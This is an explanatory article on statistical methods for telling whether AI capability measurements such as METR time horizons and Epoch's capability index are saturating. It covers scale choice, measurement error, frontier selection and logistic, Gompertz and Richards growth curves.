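# Detecting saturation in short series of AI capability measurements: statistical methods and their limits

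## The question, the data and the basic terms

A quantity saturates when its growth slows towards zero as it approaches a fixed level, as a child's height does. Whether the ability of the best AI systems is saturating has become a practical question. People usually try to answer it by fitting a curve to a capability series, which is a set of measurements of AI systems' ability ordered by the systems' release dates. They choose a formula, adjust its parameters until the curve runs close to the points, and extend the curve to predict future ability. These series are short, normally seven to twenty points.

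Quite different curves can pass close to the same few points. For example, on an invented test that measures ability in minutes, one curve starts at 4 minutes and doubles every six months without limit. Another starts at the same level and grows at almost the same pace at first, but bends towards a ceiling of 800 minutes, a level it approaches but does not pass.

| Years since first measurement | Curve without a ceiling (minutes) | Curve with a ceiling of 800 (minutes) |
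|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 31 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 128 | 111 |
| 3 | 256 | 195 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 450 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 670 |

Measuring every six months gives six points after two and a half years, and at the sixth the curves differ by only 13%. Real measurements are much less precise than that. METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do unaided, put Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on a comparable scale, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. With errors that large, six points are not enough to tell the two curves apart, yet by year five one is at 68 hours and the other at 11. The invented case is also easier than a real one, because its formulas are known, whereas fitting a curve to real data requires estimating the ceiling as well.

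METR fitted a curve without a ceiling to its measurements of AI capability. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 of those measurements and found that the fastest growth was already in the past. They acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

### Three kinds of series

The most familiar measure is the benchmark percentage. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the score is the percentage of problems that a system gets right. These scores are easy to produce, but their range is limited, because guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test and no system can score above 100%. A flattening score may therefore reflect only an instrument ceiling, meaning that the test has run out of hard problems, rather than a limit on the systems.

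*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed METR's time horizon partly to get round this. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead. The AI model then attempts each task several times. The original suite had 170 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work.

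For each model there is now a long list of successes and failures, mostly successes on short tasks and mostly failures on long ones. Logistic regression draws a smooth falling curve through that list, giving the chance of success at every task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

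where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.6. The formula gives a 65% chance on half-hour tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. The chance reaches 80% at about 12 minutes, a fifth of the horizon, which is in line with the finding of Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

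The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and still solved several tasks of more than four hours, so the description in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, "the longest task that the model can complete", is not quite accurate. The 50% chance of success describes tasks of a given length as a group, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

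*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the resulting values: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The logistic curve used to estimate a horizon describes a single model, with task length on the horizontal axis. It is unrelated to whether horizons level off from one year to the next. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the logistic formula does not produce the growth in METR's chart.

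The third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate of a single score per model from results on many benchmarks, 41 of them according to its overview. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI simultaneously fits a capability number for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale has arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no maximum. When it launched the index, Epoch AI observed that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth in ECI can therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon in minutes, so any claim that progress is slowing depends heavily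 on the choice of scale.

### Why the series are short

The trend that people care about runs only through frontier points, which are measurements of systems that scored higher than every system released before them. Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026 cover more than 200 models, but only 18 from GPT-4 onwards set a record on release. Epoch AI fits two separate lines, one through 13 reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering), which span 21 months, and one through 10 older-style models. More diligent testing would not have added many frontier points, because their number depends on how often a laboratory releases something better than everything before it.

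Systems also outgrow single benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that a model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The reasoning frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, ARC-AGI separates frontier models well for about eleven months and WeirdML for two and a half years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, presents combining easy and hard benchmarks into an index as a way to build longer series.

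Labour limits how many time horizons METR can estimate. According to METR, one evaluation involves around 1,000 runs, human reviewers who check for cheating, and at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. A series can also shrink when its task suite changes. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, 11 of them frontier points, because some old models were no longer available and others would have needed considerable adaptation. Nguyen and Fithian record that the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. By then METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

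### The vocabulary of curve fitting

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for the time horizon since 2019, or a factor of about 3.4 a year. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, then roughly linearly, and then flattens towards a ceiling, usually written K. Its inflection point is the moment when absolute growth is fastest. In the invented example, K is 800 minutes and the inflection point comes at 400 minutes, 3.8 years after the first measurement. The last of the six measurements is more than a year before the inflection point.

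The adjustable numbers in a formula are its parameters. An exponential has two, a starting level and a doubling time, and the simplest sigmoid adds a third, the ceiling. Fitting means choosing values for the parameters, which requires a measure of how far the curve is from the data. The residual at a single point is the measured value minus the value on the curve. Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models passes through 160.13 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71, so the residual is +1.58. GPT-5.3 Codex fell below the line, with a residual of −0.92. Least squares chooses the parameters that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Squaring gives larger residuals disproportionate weight, so GPT-5.5 Pro adds 2.50 to the sum and GPT-5.3 Codex only 0.85. Kwa and colleagues used least squares to find their doubling time, after taking logarithms of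 the horizons, which turns an exponential into a straight line.

Another measure is likelihood, the probability of getting the observed data if the parameters had particular values. Say a model succeeds in six of eight independent runs at a task. If its true success rate were 50%, the probability of exactly six successes would be 11%; if it were 75%, the probability would be 31%. No other rate gives a higher probability, so 75% is the maximum-likelihood estimate. In logistic regression, h and β are also chosen to maximize the likelihood.

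Any such estimate would have been somewhat different with other tasks or other runs. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the study. For the 207-day doubling time, the interval is 166 to 240 days. It assumes exponential growth, so it covers uncertainty about the doubling time but not about whether an exponential is the right curve.

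### Slowing, having a ceiling, and where the ceiling is

People who discuss a "plateau" often conflate three questions: whether growth is slowing, whether there is a ceiling, and how high that ceiling is. Answering one of these does little to answer the others.

Slowing is the easiest to check, but it can mean either that absolute gains shrink or that the growth factor falls. In the invented example, through its fourth year, the curve with a ceiling gains more minutes in each half-year than in the one before. Its growth factor falls from the start, from 1.99 in the first half-year to 1.86 in the fifth, so absolute growth speeds up while the doubling time lengthens. Recent evidence about real systems mostly points towards acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including ECI and the logarithm of the time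 horizon. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, using internal data, found that Anthropic's progress on the company's own index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Slowing growth does not imply a ceiling. If a time horizon grew by exactly one hour a year, it would take one year to go from one hour to two, two more to reach four, and four more to reach eight. Its doubling time would keep lengthening, but it would eventually pass every level. A series can also have a ceiling without showing any slowing yet, because a sigmoid far below its ceiling looks exponential, so faster growth this year does not rule out a limit later.

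Locating the ceiling is by far the hardest of the three. In the invented example, raising the ceiling tenfold, from 800 minutes to 8,000, moves the sixth point only from 111 minutes to 126, and with no ceiling it would be 128. METR says it distrusts logistic fits to its series because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them produce very different ceilings.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. AI developers have tied safeguards to measured capabilities, and for them the pace over the next few releases may be enough. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which can be judged without knowing K. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company appears to have crossed it already. Investors in data centres and students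 choosing a profession have to look further ahead, so the existence and height of a ceiling could matter more to them than next year's growth. Kwa and colleagues extended their exponential to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and got a central date of mid-2029. A ceiling of 200 hours on such tasks would delay that date, and with a ceiling of 100 hours the horizon would never reach one month.

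## Preparing the series: which scale, which points, how much error

Before fitting a curve to a capability series, an analyst decides what to plot on the vertical axis, which models to include and how much error to assume in each measurement. Any of these decisions can create a false plateau or hide a real one.

### Percentages, hours and index points

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, published several charts of AI progress with exponential curves drawn through the points. One chart covered GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions on which scores had risen from about 12% to about 94%. Mollick's curve reached 100% at the end of 2025 and stayed flat after that. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects that an exponential cannot describe a score that stops at 100%, and that the eight newest models all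 scored below Mollick's curve. Mollick's curve for GDPval, a test built from professional work tasks, was based on five scores. That curve doubled every 237 days and was at 87% on 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April.

The critic was right about the exponential, but the charts are also poor evidence for the critic's next claim, that progress is slowing, because a percentage has to flatten however fast the systems improve. The table below shows an invented system that improves at a steady rate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer.

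| Years | Log-odds | Right answers per wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 20 | 95% |

The scores follow an S-curve, the log-odds follow a straight line, and the number of right answers per wrong answer grows exponentially. Over almost exactly the range in Mollick's chart, one could accurately describe progress on the same answers as slowing, steady or accelerating, depending on the scale.

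*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounded measures have a related unbounded measure. One of its examples is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Suppose a task has n steps and a system fails at each one independently with probability ε. The system finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so its horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the horizon ten times longer. These numbers are only illustrative, because real failures are not independent. Users who hand over whole projects would notice such a gain much more than users who check every step.

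The lowest and highest attainable scores on a benchmark also often differ from 0% and 100%. Epoch AI therefore rescales benchmark scores before they enter the ECI, using (score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate). It puts the error rate at 43% for the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If a correct answer never matches a faulty answer key, the highest attainable score is 57%, and a raw score of 50% rescales to 88%. Without that correction, a series flattening at 55% would look as if AI had stalled about halfway up the scale. Random guessing scores 25% on average on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions, so the 12% in Mollick's chart is no evidence of scientific ability.

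Time horizons and the ECI have no fixed maximum, but they still produce differently shaped curves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about twelve. In hours, that increase is larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic axis it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The change looks milder still on the ECI, whose frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year after, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. When METR's result for Claude Mythos caused alarm in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed to a graph on which the same model was not far off the ECI trend.

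None of these is the true scale of ability. The spacing of ECI points depends on Epoch AI's assumption that one logistic shape links capability to score on every benchmark. METR's horizons are also among the 59 benchmarks now in the index, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation. Equal steps in log horizon are not equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon that closely followed AI success rates on these tasks would rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down, even if ability grew steadily, and the slowdown could be mistaken for the start of saturation.

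Changing the scale also moves the inflection point, or removes it. If y follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, the growth rate of ln y is r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial growth rate, and it falls from the start. The invented curve with a ceiling of 800 minutes therefore has an inflection point at 3.8 years in minutes but none on a logarithmic axis. So a claim that the fastest growth is already past means little unless the scale is given. A ceiling is less sensitive to the choice of scale, since a limit of 800 minutes is still a limit in log minutes. It disappears only if it lies at the very end of a scale, such as 100%, because log-odds stretch that point to infinity.

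A log scale is the sensible default for time horizons, mainly because METR's errors are multiplicative. A factor-of-two error is 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the last few points would almost entirely determine a least-squares fit in hours.

### Which models become points

For its study of acceleration, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. The usual method keeps only frontier points. Another keeps the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants. The third, the daily maximum, assigns each day the best score achieved so far, which produces a step function. The fourth, daily interpolation, connects successive records with straight lines instead.

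Epoch AI's broad conclusions about acceleration held under all four. A search for saturation may be more sensitive to the choice, because a plateau is largely an absence of new records. If progress stopped tomorrow, a frontier-only series would gain no more points, and a curve fitted to it a year later would be the same as one fitted today. The daily maximum does show the time since the last record, but it ends with a flat run even when progress is normal, which biases a fit towards finding a ceiling. A series of named releases can show stalls or declines, but companies' marketing decisions then determine which models are included.

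Drawing straight lines between records removes an artefact caused by changes in the pace of releases. Suppose ability rises by 12 points a year, and developers switch from yearly releases to monthly ones. The daily maximum lags behind true ability by an average of 6 points under yearly releases and half a point under monthly releases. It therefore gains an extra 5.5 points around the switch, which looks like a burst of progress. Interpolation avoids this, but the value for a day in June may then depend on a model released in September, so a forecaster has to exclude later releases before interpolating.

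Most rows in the daily versions add no new information. From GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026 there are about 1,270 days but only 18 ECI records. Treating the days as independent measurements would make the standard errors roughly eight times too small (the square root of 1,270/18).

Keeping only record scores also causes a problem, because a model can set a record by being lucky as well as by being better. If ability stopped improving and developers kept releasing equally good models, each measured with its own random error, the second release would have a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third one in three, and so on. Twenty releases would produce an average of 3.6 records, counting the first, and the best score would on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the true level. On a chart, this noise would look like growth that is gradually levelling off. When ability really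 is rising, a lucky score can keep a slightly better later model out of the series. METR considers it hardly meaningful whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best, but that difference determines whether the model is included in a frontier-only series.

Some candidate models never get a score. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

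### How much error each point carries

METR computes its 95% intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, tasks within them and attempts at each task. For most models, the interval runs from about half to twice the estimate. The first five rows below are METR's January 2026 estimates, and the last comes from Cotra.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
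| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 5.5 |

The lower limit for Opus 4.6 is about as tight as the others, but the upper limit is much looser. To bound a model from above, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had too few of them. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours. Of 19 software-engineering tasks estimated at more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Repeating the attempts would not help much, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were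 independent.

Treating every curve that fits between these bars as plausible overstates the uncertainty about the trend, because all the models take the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model near that level benefits. The intervals of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap from 170 to 480 minutes, but according to a METR reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, differences between models are generally significant because the uncertainty comes largely from the suite.

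In symbols,

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + c + e,

where c is an error common to all models and e belongs to one model. A constant c moves the whole series up or down. It changes the starting level of an exponential and multiplies the ceiling of a saturating curve by 2ᶜ, but leaves the doubling time and the date of the inflection point alone. For example, if METR averaged its testers' times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, task lengths would rise by about 25%. If every horizon rose by the same 25%, that would be a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

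Errors that affect only long tasks are far more serious, because they distort the trend at the recent end of the series. METR had human completion times for 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. According to METR, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are also likely to be overestimated, since overestimating a task moves it up the list. If the true lengths of the longest tasks were half the estimates, the newest models' horizons could be overstated by up to a factor of two while GPT-4's would be unaffected, and the chart would show an acceleration that never happened. Underestimating the longest tasks would instead produce a false plateau.

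METR tried to estimate how noise in the task lengths affects time horizons by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The method is shaky, and METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction for frontier models. Still, the correction almost entirely affects the most recent points, which matter most for detecting a bend.

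Changing the suite had a similar effect. Version 1.1, introduced in January 2026, lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. The gap between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so a series that includes estimates from both versions probably combines two slightly different measures.

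Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also mistakenly included a penalty on steep success curves (regularisation, a common way to keep parameters from taking extreme values), which made every fitted curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks. Making that curve shallower moves the crossing to a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. For weak models the penalty tended to shorten the horizon instead. The series therefore climbed too steeply, and the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

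Even without mistakes, the last point depends heavily on modelling choices. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the better results because a few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Fitting other reasonable curves reduces recent horizons by up to 35%. Using only tasks that METR has kept private reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did exceptionally well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Most of these alternatives stay inside the published interval, but a fit that treats "12 hours" as exact overstates the precision of its most influential point.

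### Telling an instrument ceiling from a real one

An instrument ceiling flattens percentage scores, but with time horizons it is more likely to widen the error bars. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the estimates could look similar for some time whether the frontier had stopped at 12 hours or was still advancing rapidly. An analyst can still create a false plateau by plotting every model beyond METR's 16-hour limit of reliable measurement at 16 hours, or by leaving those models out and carrying the last reliable record forward.

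Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a definition that helps. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the test allows. If the models are indistinguishable but still well short of that, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again. Their saturation index compares the best score with the fifth best:

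S = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²).

The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

The index measures how closely the top scores bunch together much better than it measures how close they are to the ceiling. It uses the best score so far in place of the maximum, so it does not show whether higher scores are possible. On a 400-question test, top scores of 94% and 90% give an index of 0.80, while 44% and 40% give 0.94, even though more than half of the second test is unsolved. The index also depends on how the standard error accounts for test size. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. Using all 400 lowers the index for 94% and 90% from 0.80 to 0.01. Across their benchmarks, this change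 left the ranking much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category.

In a study of 60 benchmarks, the most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and a small test set. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those older than five, a trend too weak to be statistically significant by itself. The effect of size is partly a product of how the saturation index is calculated, since more questions lower it even when the scores are identical. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly less likely to be saturated than multiple-choice ones. The 43% may be the most useful figure for someone assembling a capability series, because it means that even a recent benchmark needs checking.

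Reading the items that the best models keep failing can help show whether a plateau is real. If those items have wrong answer keys or unfair scoring, flaws in the test explain the flattening. OpenAI found this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where the scoring of many frequently failed tasks rejected working solutions. Repeated failure on sound items, with scores well below the attainable maximum, would be much better evidence of a real plateau.

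Another option is to require higher reliability on the same tasks. Marcus argued correctly that METR's suite still had plenty of headroom at 80% success. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, far shorter than the longest tasks. If the 80% series keeps climbing after the 50% series can no longer be measured reliably, a plateau in ability is unlikely. However, the two series are not independent, because METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve. Alternative curves raise recent 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

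The most convincing check is to give the same models harder tasks. With its original suite, METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. It said, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, that it did not believe the upper limit reflected the model's actual capabilities. After METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks, the estimate barely moved, but the upper limit fell to about 12 hours. If the old suite had been keeping the estimate too low, it should have jumped. Models that tie on an exhausted test but separate on a harder one were never on a plateau. A plateau is possible if they still tie when the harder test includes sound tasks that they fail. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR extended its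 suite again in November 2026 with tasks that take people far longer than any in the original.

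## Choosing the candidate curves

After preparing the series, the analyst must choose which formulas to fit. Each formula includes an assumption about how growth changes as the measured ability rises. The growth equation shows this assumption most clearly because it gives the speed of increase, y′, at any level y. Dividing y′ by y gives the relative growth rate, and dividing 0.69 by that rate gives the current doubling time.

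### Curves without a ceiling

One growth equation covers the four most common unbounded curves:

y′ = r·y^p.

*A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase* (2015) takes the generalized-growth model from demography and uses it to describe epidemics that grow more slowly than exponentially. The exponent p determines the shape of the curve, and r determines how fast it rises.

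| Curve | Formula | Growth equation | p | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | y′ = b | 0 | twice as long after each doubling |
| Power law | y = a(t + s)^m | y′ = my/(t + s) | 1 − 1/m | proportional to t + s |
| Exponential | y = y₀·exp(rt) | y′ = ry | 1 | constant |
| Hyperbola | y = a/(T − t) | y′ = y²/a | 2 | half as long after each doubling |

Here b is the yearly gain, y₀ the starting level, s a shift of the starting date, m the steepness of the power law, and T the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite. The constant a sets the overall level.

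Small changes in p have very large effects. The invented series from the introduction starts at 4 minutes with a doubling time of six months. After five years it reaches 68 hours if p is 1, 13 hours if p is 0.9, and about 9,000 hours if p is 1.1. A curve that slows but has no ceiling can look like a saturating one for years. At year five, the curve with p = 0.9 is only 16% above the invented curve with a ceiling of 800 minutes. By year ten it has reached 400 hours, while the curve with the ceiling is at a little over 13.

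When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve becomes infinite 1/((p − 1)g) years from now, where g is the current relative growth rate. For p = 1.1 in the invented series, that is 7.2 years after the start. No real measurement becomes infinite, so such a curve can only describe a limited period. *Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* (2025), a paper on tumours in mice, allows for temporary faster-than-exponential growth but treats p below 1 as the case that usually matters. That is less obvious for AI, because METR's doubling time is shorter for models since 2023 than for the whole period since 2019.

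### The logistic and the Gompertz

A saturating curve combines growth with a brake. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write this as y′ = k·H(y)·y, where H is a damping term that is 1 when y is tiny and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The simplest choice is a straight line, H = 1 − y/K, which gives the logistic curve that Verhulst proposed for populations in 1838:

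y = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))), with y′ = k·y·(1 − y/K).

In the logistic curve, K is the ceiling, k is the relative growth rate when the curve is far below the ceiling, and t0 is the date of the inflection point. Absolute growth peaks at kK/4 per year, when the curve reaches half its ceiling, and the curve is symmetrical around that point.

The logistic curve assumes that the proportional growth rate falls linearly as the level rises. This makes sense for a new product that spreads by word of mouth, because each sale leaves one fewer person who has not yet bought it. Nobody has identified a comparable pool that AI capability is using up. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even in ordinary diffusion, growth can slow in quite a different pattern, for instance if early and late adopters behave differently.

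The Gompertz curve brakes earlier. Its formula and growth equation are

y = K·exp(−exp(−k(t − t0))), with y′ = k·y·ln(K/y).

The Gompertz curve is based on a law that Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) traces how, from the 1920s, the curve came to be used to forecast tobacco sales, railway traffic and demand for cars, and later to model the growth of tumours and bacteria. Its inflection point lies at 1/e of the ceiling, or 36.8%. Each doubling of y lowers the relative growth rate by the same amount, 0.69k, so the curve bends visibly on a logarithmic chart from the first point onwards, whereas a logistic looks straight until it is fairly near the ceiling.

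In the formula above, k is the Gompertz curve's relative growth rate at the inflection point, and the maximum absolute growth rate is kK/e. The curve has no fixed early growth rate for k to represent, because relative growth is faster the further back one goes. Tjørve and Tjørve complain that a very large number of papers misinterpret k.

### The Richards curve

Richards (1959), in *A Flexible Growth Function for Empirical Use*, published a curve with a fourth parameter, ν, that controls when the brake takes hold. According to *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of COVID-19 outbreak severity* (2020), Richards started from three well-known growth functions, including the logistic and the Gompertz, and looked for one formula that contained them all. In the notation used here it is

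y = K(1 + ν·exp(−k(t − t0)))^(−1/ν).

To get the growth equation, write u for the expression in the outer brackets, so that (y/K)^ν = 1/u. Differentiating y gives y′ = (k/ν)·y·(u − 1)/u, and since (u − 1)/u = 1 − 1/u,

y′ = (k/ν)·y·(1 − (y/K)^ν).

The main properties follow from this equation:

- Far below the ceiling, (y/K)^ν is close to zero and the relative growth rate is k/ν.
- Absolute growth peaks where the derivative of y(1 − (y/K)^ν) is zero. That requires (1 + ν)(y/K)^ν = 1, so the inflection point lies at a height of K(1 + ν)^(−1/ν). At this height u = 1 + ν, which happens at t = t0.
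- With ν = 1 the formula is the logistic and the inflection height is K/2.
- As ν approaches 0, (1 + νx)^(−1/ν) approaches exp(−x). The formula turns into the Gompertz and the inflection height into K/e.

The relative growth rate at the inflection point is k/(1 + ν), which is ν/(1 + ν) of the early rate.

| ν | Inflection height (share of ceiling) | Ceiling ÷ inflection height | Relative growth rate at inflection (share of early rate) |
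|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (Gompertz) | 36.8% | 2.72 | near 0% |
| 0.1 | 38.6% | 2.59 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 41.0% | 2.44 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 44.4% | 2.25 | 33% |
| 1 (logistic) | 50.0% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 1.73 | 67% |
| 4 | 66.9% | 1.50 | 80% |
| 10 | 78.7% | 1.27 | 91% |

The last column matters most for anyone looking for early signs of saturation. With ν = 10, a series at 79% of its ceiling has a doubling time only a tenth longer than at the start. With ν = 0.1, the doubling time is already eleven times its starting value at 39% of the ceiling.

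The next table gives three saturating curves that all start at 4 minutes, double in about six months at first, and have a ceiling of 800 minutes.

| Years | Exponential | Gompertz | Logistic | Richards, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 | 35 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 256 | 71 | 195 | 255 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 124 | 450 | 739 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 191 | 670 | 800 |

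After three years, the Richards curve with ν = 4 is within half a per cent of the exponential, but after five it has essentially stopped growing.

The choice of curve also determines what ceiling an analyst infers from a small slowdown. Suppose the relative growth rate fell by exactly 10% while the measurements rose from 4 to 128 minutes. The ceiling would be 228 minutes for a Richards curve with ν = 4 and about 21 hours for a logistic curve. For a Gompertz curve, it would be 4.5 × 10¹⁵ minutes, or more than eight billion years, which is effectively no ceiling. All three curves fit the observed slowdown, so the difference comes entirely from the formula.

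Software and papers write the Richards curve in several ways, so the parameters need checking before comparing them. *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China* (2020) uses y′ = r·y·(1 − (y/K)^a), where r is k/ν and a is ν in the notation above. As *A parsimonious description and cross-country analysis of COVID-19 epidemic curve* (2020) notes, r is the growth rate when y is near zero, not at the first measurement. Another common version leaves out the ν in front of the exponential. Its location parameter is the inflection date only if ν = 1, and otherwise the inflection comes ln(ν)/k earlier. With ν = 0.25 and k = 1 per year, the inflection is 1.4 years later than the location parameter, because ln(ν) is negative.

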